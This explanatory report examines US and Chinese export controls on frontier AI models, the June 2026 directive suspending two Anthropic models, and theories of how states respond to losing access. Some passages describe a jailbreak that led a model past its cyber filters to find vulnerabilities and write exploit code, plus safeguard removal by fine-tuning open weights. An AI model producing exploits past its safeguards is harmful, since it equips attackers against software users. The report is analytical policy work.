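# Do national restrictions on frontier AI models lead other states to wall off their own?

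## What a frontier model is and how a state can close its borders to one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in most other countries use them across a border. Until 2026, the question of whether one government's restrictions on its frontier models would lead other governments to close off their own was largely hypothetical. In June of that year, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model. The ban lasted 18 days, and Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. In October, about four months after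 the ban began, China published draft export controls on its own most advanced models. The US ban may have prompted the Chinese draft, but the timing alone is far from enough to show that it did.

### From "most capable" to a legal threshold

"Frontier" describes a moving target, and a regulation needs a fixed test. The Chinese draft, known as Announcement 48, contains three, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) (MOFCOM is China's Ministry of Commerce). A model that meets any one of them would fall under the controls:

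- training that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic;
- a size of at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance or for something narrower such as usage or training efficiency.

Which companies a rule covers depends on the test it uses. By ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had used 10²⁶ training operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had more than two trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of the network for any given task, so a count of training operations makes these models look weaker than they are. A developer can avoid a parameter threshold by designing a model to fall below it, and model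 rankings vary depending on who compiles them.

The learned numbers are called the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer, given enough computing power. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its training data and code may stay private. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights. With hosted access, the weights stay with the provider, and the user reaches the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explained that downloaded weights give a business in India more control over where the model runs, what happens to its data and the total cost. The business also has a copy that no provider can switch off.

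### Export licences and deemed exports

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item or technology to a foreign recipient. A licensing rule is not necessarily a ban, as the consultant Leonhard Xu pointed out in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). China's export catalogue lists some technologies that nobody may export and others that companies may export with a licence.

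In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, an item can be covered by the regulations and still not need a licence. BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool against chip sales to China. They take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the June 2026 directive was one of them.

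Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, if a California laboratory shows a controlled design to an Indian employee who has since gained permanent residency in Britain, it needs a licence only if sending the design to Britain would require one. The rule does not cover US citizens, green-card holders or refugees. BIS justifies the rule by arguing that nothing discloses sensitive know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, a foreign firm that holds controlled American technology may also need a licence before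 sharing it with an employee from a third country.

### What a state can stop and what it cannot recall

Hosted access, model weights, technical knowledge and computing power cross borders when people abroad use a frontier model or learn how to build one. A government's control over each differs.

Hosted access is the easiest kind to stop because the provider runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests within hours. Blocking only some users is harder. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers to comply. Rozenshtein explains that it did so because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee might also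 reach a restricted model indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that calls it in the background.

No government can take back the answers a model has already given. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Answers collected before access is cut off are just as useful afterwards.

The legal basis for stopping hosted access is weaker than the technical means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the problem. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" only if it involves a "release", which BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines as an inspection that reveals the technology or a spoken or written exchange of it. A person typing questions to a model never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and BIS has previously classed cloud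 computing as a service outside its regulations. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, but the regulations exclude object code (machine-readable programs) from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can work back from it to source code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, evidently because its members doubted that existing law was enough.

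Shivam cites the ministry's assurance that the restrictions in the Chinese draft would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps.

Weights fit export law much better, because they are the technology itself. A state can forbid a company to send closed weights abroad, and the company can keep them on guarded servers. R Street, a Washington think tank, objected that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors track by serial number. That seems too strong, because a provider's servers are also a chokepoint, as the speed of Anthropic's shutdown showed. The objection does hold once a copy has escaped, and it holds for open-weight models from the day of release, so a control on open weights can only cover models that are not yet public. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight AI, adds that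 users can strip out a model's safeguards by training it further, and so counts irreversibility among the main risks of open release. US and Chinese regulators have both accepted the limit. US rules exempt technology that its owner has published without restriction, and the Chinese draft leaves out whatever is already public. ChinaTalk argues that this gives Chinese developers an incentive to rush out new models before the rule is final.

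Technical knowledge spreads through papers and people. A state can require a licence before a foreign colleague sees controlled work, and it can list unpublished methods as controlled, as the Chinese draft does with source code, architecture design and training techniques. It cannot make researchers forget what they know or take back a paper that others have read. American law largely leaves published work alone by exempting fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption ends when a researcher or company decides to keep the results private. Commercial AI laboratories keep a good deal private, so regulators can probably control much of what their staff know. However, Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would have affected few ordinary users but would have shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, perhaps including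 some of those needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Computing power means the chips that train and run models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but a company can also rent chips that sit in another country. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Chips already installed abroad can also require fresh authorisation if the data centre starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States therefore keeps a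 legal hold on exported chips that it could never have on published weights. However, enforcement depends on foreign data centres' records of their customers, and the United States cannot undo a model that someone has already trained on the chips.

### Outbound controls, inbound barriers and fallback capacity

An outbound control is a state's restriction on foreigners obtaining or using its own models or the technology behind them. One example is the American "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), the rule would have required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and officials would have refused applications by default. It exempted open-weight models and recipients in a limited group of allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and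 Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed it.

An inbound barrier is a state's restriction on the use of foreign models within its territory or government. In the best-known forerunner, the first Trump administration threatened in 2020 to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). A rule forbidding government officials to use a foreign chatbot would be a smaller barrier of the same kind.

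Fallback capacity is a domestic or otherwise secure alternative that a state keeps ready in case it loses access to foreign models, while still allowing their use. In June, companies that had built on the two suspended models needed a fallback on a smaller scale, and they could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the directive did not cover. A state might fund a national model, or reserve enough chips to run a downloaded one, while its ministries keep buying American services.

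Only outbound controls and inbound barriers count as walling off, because only they take away something people could otherwise use, whereas fallback capacity adds an option. This distinction also keeps the claim that restrictions spread testable, since almost any industrial policy would confirm it if every publicly funded model counted as a wall. Fallback capacity becomes a barrier when a government orders its agencies to use only the national model. Draft rules are another borderline case. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported on 20 November that Chinese exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies, although the list itself was still a proposal.

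### Four explanations for a second restriction

If one state restricts its models and a second does so some months later, the first restriction may have helped cause the second in three ways. The second government may be retaliating, to penalize the first or to gain something to bargain with. It may be imitating, because the first rule showed how to write one or made writing one respectable. Or it may be protecting itself against losing access to the first state's models. It is also possible that both governments are reacting to a common cause, such as fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which case the second would have acted even if the first had done nothing.

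Four kinds of evidence help to tell these apart.

| Explanation | Timing | Stated reason | Whom the rule targets | Earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Days or weeks after the first restriction; relief if the first state backs down | The first state's measure, by name | The first state and its companies | None, or a draft held in reserve |
| Imitation | After the text of the first rule is public | Foreign practice or international standards | The same categories and thresholds as the first rule | None before the first rule |
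| Protection against a cut-off | After a loss of access or a credible threat; no relief when access returns | Dependence on a foreign supplier | Suppliers that could withdraw, or that answer to a government that could | Possibly old, with new money or urgency |
| Common cause | After an event or discovery that alarmed both states | The danger itself | The dangerous capability, whoever the foreign user is | Older than the first restriction |

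Stated reasons are the weakest of the four, since officials choose them for an audience. The Chinese ministry justified Announcement 48 by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, instead described a routine update that would keep core technology from leaving the country. A rule's targets are harder to disguise, because its text has to name the technologies and recipients it covers.

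China's export controls on rare earths, a case from outside AI, show signs of both retaliation and imitation. On 9 October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on these metals, which are used in magnets and electronics. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to an American measure of 29 September, which had extended US controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The date and the stated reason suggest retaliation, but the content of the rules also suggests imitation. Like the American rules, they reached goods made abroad with controlled content and covered firms at least half owned by listed companies. Retaliation could explain when China acted, and imitation could explain how it wrote the rules. Some of the drafting had probably begun before the American measure,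 since China issued six announcements only ten days later, so the measure may have affected when China adopted the policy more than whether it did.

A state can also respond to one kind of restriction with another. After the threat of an inbound barrier against TikTok in 2020, Beijing imposed an outbound control by adding algorithms to its export catalogue. Outbound controls can also be a form of protection. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies that give China leverage over the rest of the world, and a state with leverage may hope to deter others from cutting it off without having to replace what it imports.

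Plans that a state made before another state acted are the best evidence against a causal link, but they are seldom conclusive. China has added to its catalogue regularly since 2001, so one more entry is weak evidence of American influence, though an entry of a wholly new kind is stronger evidence. A government can also hold a draft for years until another state's action makes it easy to publish. Where that seems to have happened, comparing the old draft with the final rule can show what the second state added, dropped or hurried after the first one acted.

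## How the United States has restricted its models

The first American control on frontier models was a published rule that covered copies of a model's weights, but nobody enforced it. The second was a private letter that took effect the same evening and stopped people from using two models at all.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. According to JD Supra (2025), the rule took effect that day, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry for models, 4E091, to the US control list, which gives each controlled technology a number so exporters can check whether they need a licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a figure that China later used in Announcement 48.

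The rule did not cover hosted access. A company in Warsaw or Mumbai could have kept using an American model through an app or an API, and a licence would have been needed only to send it a copy of the weights. Because the rule exempted open weights, a developer that could not send its weights to one Polish bank could still have published them for everyone, including foreign armies.

The rule also applied to models that no American company had built. US law already covered some foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS extended this principle so that the newly controlled weights would fall under US export law anywhere in the world. A developer in the Gulf that trained a large closed model on American chips could therefore have needed US government permission to export it.

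The effect of the US AI diffusion rule on a country depended on which of three groups it was in. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 favoured allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the least favoured group. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls the rest the "middle tier" and compares their national caps on computing power to Allied rationing in the First World War. This tier included India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and most EU members, among them Poland, so the rule divided the EU's single market.

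In May 2025, just before the compliance date, BIS promised not to enforce 4E091, but the entry stayed in the regulations until it was formally rescinded 18 months later. Harvard Law Review treats the entry as already gone by June 2026 and gives this as a reason the Commerce Department could not rely on it against Anthropic, although it was still in the regulations then. The entry would have been little help, because it covered model weights and the government wanted to stop access.

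### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

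According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers set off the directive. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

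Until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to the letter quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The covered transactions included passing a model from one foreign country to another and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

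Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some basis for concern about that risk, but says the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner.

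The directive did not exempt allies. It applied equally to users in London, Tokyo and Moscow, although the AI Diffusion Rule would have favoured Britain and Japan. Inside the United States, it covered people on temporary work visas, including some of Anthropic's staff.

It is doubtful whether using a model through an API counts as an export, partly because of three BIS advisory opinions on cloud software from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the agency's website. Rozenshtein suggested that export controls might still apply, because each answer from a model might itself count as controlled technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. Harvard Law Review replied that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and never identified any such item. It found the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already reach some cloud services, an even weaker basis for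 the restrictions. Congress has barred the president from using those powers against "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. Applying for licences was hardly practical for a service that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. HSF Kramer noted that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users next time, a similar order could cut off only foreigners. That would do less harm to American business, which would probably make the order easier to issue.

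Anthropic obeyed but objected the same day that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. This one consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company warned that recalling models on these grounds would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

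Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. It reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the directive denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China. However, Anthropic had an interest in this result.

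More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what this new use of export controls meant for American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The order was withdrawn a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

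### The government's case

News Times reports that Lutnick did not explain in his letter why he thought the restrictions were necessary. The case for them has to rely on what officials said later and what Anthropic had already conceded.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and had kept it from the public for this reason. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind filters. At its launch, Anthropic warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days later, officials had a report of a bypass from researchers at one of the largest American technology companies. The officials could not know that evening whether the bypass was minor. If they waited and it turned out to be serious, attackers might obtain working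 exploits that nobody could take back.

The government did not have a better procedure ready either. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to design a framework for reviewing new models, and they had until August to do it. The administration also believed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

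Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the directive before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He told the committee that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked who had done the evaluation, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

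In June, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, attributed the directive to disappointing controls on chips. It said China had found other ways to get computing power and train capable models, so officials looked for something else to restrict.

These arguments support a short pause better than they support a rule about nationality. An American criminal who could get around the filters would have been as dangerous as a foreign one, while a hospital's security team in Toronto posed no threat. The Commerce Department probably based the rule on nationality because export law is the authority it has. Similarly, the argument about China would justify excluding China, and perhaps the countries that might pass access on to it, but not Britain or Japan.

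The evidence about the danger is also unsettled. Kessler named CAISI as the source of the government's assessments, but Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both could be true if officials acted on an early view that later testing corrected. CAISI's assessment would help resolve this, but Kessler did not tell the committee what it contained.

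Members of both parties were uneasy about the process. Kessler confirmed that the June letter imposing the requirement had not gone through interagency review and argued that it did not need to. An ordinary licence application goes to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy for review, so granting a single exception to the requirement would have involved more departments than imposing it did.

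### How the directive ended

The Commerce Department loosened the directive in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. His letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Mayer Brown. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could vet each of its users. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

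On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fortune reports that Lutnick explained on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that this blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It said the classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators, faster warnings about jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for testing.

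The directive ended entirely through dealings between one company and its own government. Nobody appears to have demanded anything from the foreign states whose citizens had lost access, which suggests that the directive was not meant to pressure them. Those states therefore had nothing to offer that would have ended it sooner.

Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the directive as revoked, while S&P Global calls the reversal partial. The licence requirement was revoked, but on 30 June only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners in the US and abroad.

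### The executive order and OpenAI's delayed model

The framework that was not ready in June comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mostly about defending American computer systems. It tells agencies to strengthen their networks, sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the Treasury, and asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools.

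Section 3 of the order, which deals with new models, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose with the government. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does, although summaries of the order often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

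The order contains no rule on exports or foreign nationals, and it states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require licences for two models.

That same month, OpenAI limited a release under the voluntary approach, without a legal order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and the smaller models Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) went further in Fortune, reporting that the government had to clear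 customers first. TechSpot (2026), citing The Information, also described case-by-case approval, and said the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models.

The delay applied to nearly everyone, including Americans, so it was not an outbound control in the sense of a restriction on foreigners. OpenAI expected to release the models generally within weeks. But it was in a poor position to refuse, because the government had taken its competitor's best model off the market two weeks earlier. Kessler made the connection openly in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal"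 to limit the spread of their models.

### Whether controls tightened after the G7 summit

G7 leaders met at Evian in France in mid-June, a few days after the directive. The strictest legally binding American control on models came before the summit. Lutnick relaxed it on 26 June and withdrew it four days later. An October CEPA article claimed that American controls tightened after the summit, but the legally binding ones loosened. During the summit, the Jerusalem Post (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the administration had an open line to its allies about Anthropic's model.

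The claim that the United States has restricted its models is easier to defend if it includes informal control. OpenAI's limited release began the week after the summit. Two days after the government withdrew its controls, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) still described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models. Anthropic had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through Project Glasswing, and the European Commission was still negotiating for access. No licence requirement is known to have prevented this access by then, but the company was still coordinating its releases with a government that could restore the controls by letter.

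Formal controls on models therefore loosened after the summit, but the government kept, and perhaps increased, its informal influence over who gets a new model first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, which describes the events of that June better than "steadily tightening" does.

### The November rule on remote computing

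BIS released the next formal measure, a rule on remote access to computing power, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Since 2023, companies with headquarters or a parent in China have needed a licence to receive advanced American chips anywhere in the world (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). The new rule also requires them to have a licence to rent these chips on a large scale from data centres in third countries.

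A supplier needs a licence to give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's computing over several sites. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), restricted companies are those from 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that already serve these companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, are exempt.

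The rule leaves foreigners free to use American models, but it affects who can build models and for whom. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone rents computing power to train or supply a model for a restricted company. If a developer in Singapore rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese client, the rule would cover the data centre even though the client never used the chips.

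The rules also place some burden on countries they do not target. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips but must investigate their customers. If a data centre will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones.

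The rule has the same legal weakness as the June directive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and adds that BIS had supported the bill on foreign remote access. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. Unlike the June letter, the rule is public, sets a numerical limit and allows comments until 19 January 2027.

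### The rules in force in December 2026

No published American rule now bars foreigners from using a particular model, and none requires a licence for a model's weights based on the computing power used to train it. The Commerce Department could in principle have sent another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic without announcing it, though an order about a widely used model would be hard to keep secret.

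The deemed-export rules still apply to unpublished technology. The strictest controls in force are the chip licences and the new rule on remote computing, which mainly target China and other countries under an arms embargo. Users in allied countries face no legal restrictions on access to American models, but no law guarantees that access. Executive Order 14409 does not protect it, and the Commerce Department still claims the power to restrict a model by letter, without public notice or review by other departments.

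## Why losing access, or fearing to, changes another state's policy

An allied government's best response to the risk of losing American models depends on how much harm a cut-off would do, how likely one is and what the alternatives are. Political scientists and economists developed a theory of such decisions mainly for banking, and it needs some adjustment to fit AI.

### How control of a hub becomes power over others

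*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the shape of the networks that carry money and information. Newcomers tend to connect to banks, servers or other nodes that already have many ties, partly because a service is worth more when others use it, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Companies build networks this way because it is efficient and profitable, usually without thinking about foreign policy. Leaving a hub is then hard because a competitor must offer something better and persuade many users to move at about the same time.

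A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect". To do either, the state also needs suitable laws and agencies. On the internet, the United States could make technology companies hand over foreigners' records, but it had no institution that could order them to exclude another country. In banking it had both powers, as long as its allies agreed.

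American AI providers were clearly under US jurisdiction before June 2026, but nobody knew whether the government had a legal tool to cut off foreigners. The directive showed that it did, at least if the company obeys before a court can rule. Providers can also monitor how their services are used. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. A foreign ministry that uses the same service for ordinary work also sends its requests through an American company.

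The comparison with banking is imperfect. A bank joins a payment system because other banks are in it, but a chatbot does not become much more useful as more people use it. Frontier AI is concentrated mainly because it is expensive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument markets such as oil, where buyers can turn to many suppliers. Open-weight models make AI somewhat more like those markets, because a state can keep its own copy.

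A government that has lost access, or fears it will, starts to treat an ordinary commercial service as a strategic risk. It may isolate itself or help build an alternative. In *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026), Farrell told Krugman in September 2026 that the situation was "not an equilibrium" unless the dominant power was extremely careful. He said that the more the United States used its chokepoints, the more likely others were to defend themselves or retaliate.

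A single cut-off can therefore affect another state's policy even if it does little damage. Key (2026) noted in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the June directive caused little disruption because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. She argued that even a quick reversal would not undo what Britain had learned about Washington's willingness to control access.

Farrell and Newman expect the fastest change if America's allies leave, because Western European states control some hubs themselves or could credibly build replacements. That is plausible for payments, since SWIFT, the main messaging system, has its headquarters near Brussels. It is much less plausible for frontier AI because most of the computing power is outside Europe, so European governments may lack the means to leave even if they have good reasons to.

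### Why separate defences can leave everyone worse off

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this into mathematics. Their simplest version has one dominant country, the "hegemon", which sells a financial service to firms everywhere. Foreign firms can use this service, a home alternative or a mixture. The hegemon's service becomes more productive as more firms around the world use it, and each home alternative becomes more productive as more domestic firms use it. Events happen in a fixed order:

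1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies or limits on what its own firms buy, and cannot change them later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm can pay what the hegemon asks and adjust its purchases as told, or it can lose the service.
3. Firms that accepted produce with the service, and any that refused produce without it.

The payment can be money, and in the wider theory it can also be a political concession. A firm accepts if

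V − T ≥ V°,

where V is what it earns with the service, T is the payment and V° is what it would earn without the service. The hegemon asks for as much as it can get, so T = V − V°. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm earns 100 with the service and 40 without it. The hegemon takes 60, and the firm is left with 40, as if it had refused.

The firm's government therefore gains nothing by raising V, because the hegemon takes any increase. It gains only by raising V°, which is what the firm can earn without the hegemon. Every purchase of the foreign service takes business from the home alternative, which makes the alternative less productive and lowers V°. In the simplest version, the government's best policy is to ban the foreign service and subsidise the home one. If this raises V° from 40 to 75, the ban is worthwhile even though the firm gives up a service worth 100.

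Other governments follow the same reasoning. Each country that leaves makes the hegemon's service less productive for those that remain, which gives them another reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Each government ignores the harm its exit does to the others, and all of them end up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce anyone. The hegemon also loses, because no countries are left for it to coerce.

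The total ban comes from the simplified assumptions. In the general version, governments only tend toward a ban, and sometimes they should do nothing. A defensive policy is worthwhile only if it can improve how the country would fare without the hegemon, for example by giving a domestic industry the scale it needs. A country with too few users to make a domestic AI model much better would therefore gain little by shutting out foreign ones.

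The hegemon can earn more by limiting in advance how much it takes. Suppose it promises to take only a tenth of what the firm earns with the service. The firm keeps 90, which is more than the 75 it could earn behind a ban, so its government lets it use the service. The hegemon collects 10 instead of the nothing it would get under a ban. If it took too much, other countries would leave. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this is one reason powerful states set up international organisations whose rules bind them. Proposals to guarantee allies' access to American AI rely on similar reasoning.

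The United States has a good deal to lose here. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* notes that the government's own AI Action Plan aimed to spread American systems around the world. Anthropic says 80% of its consumer use is overseas, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*. In the theory, the hegemon can bind itself, but it is unclear how an American administration would do so while the Commerce Department can still restrict a model by letter.

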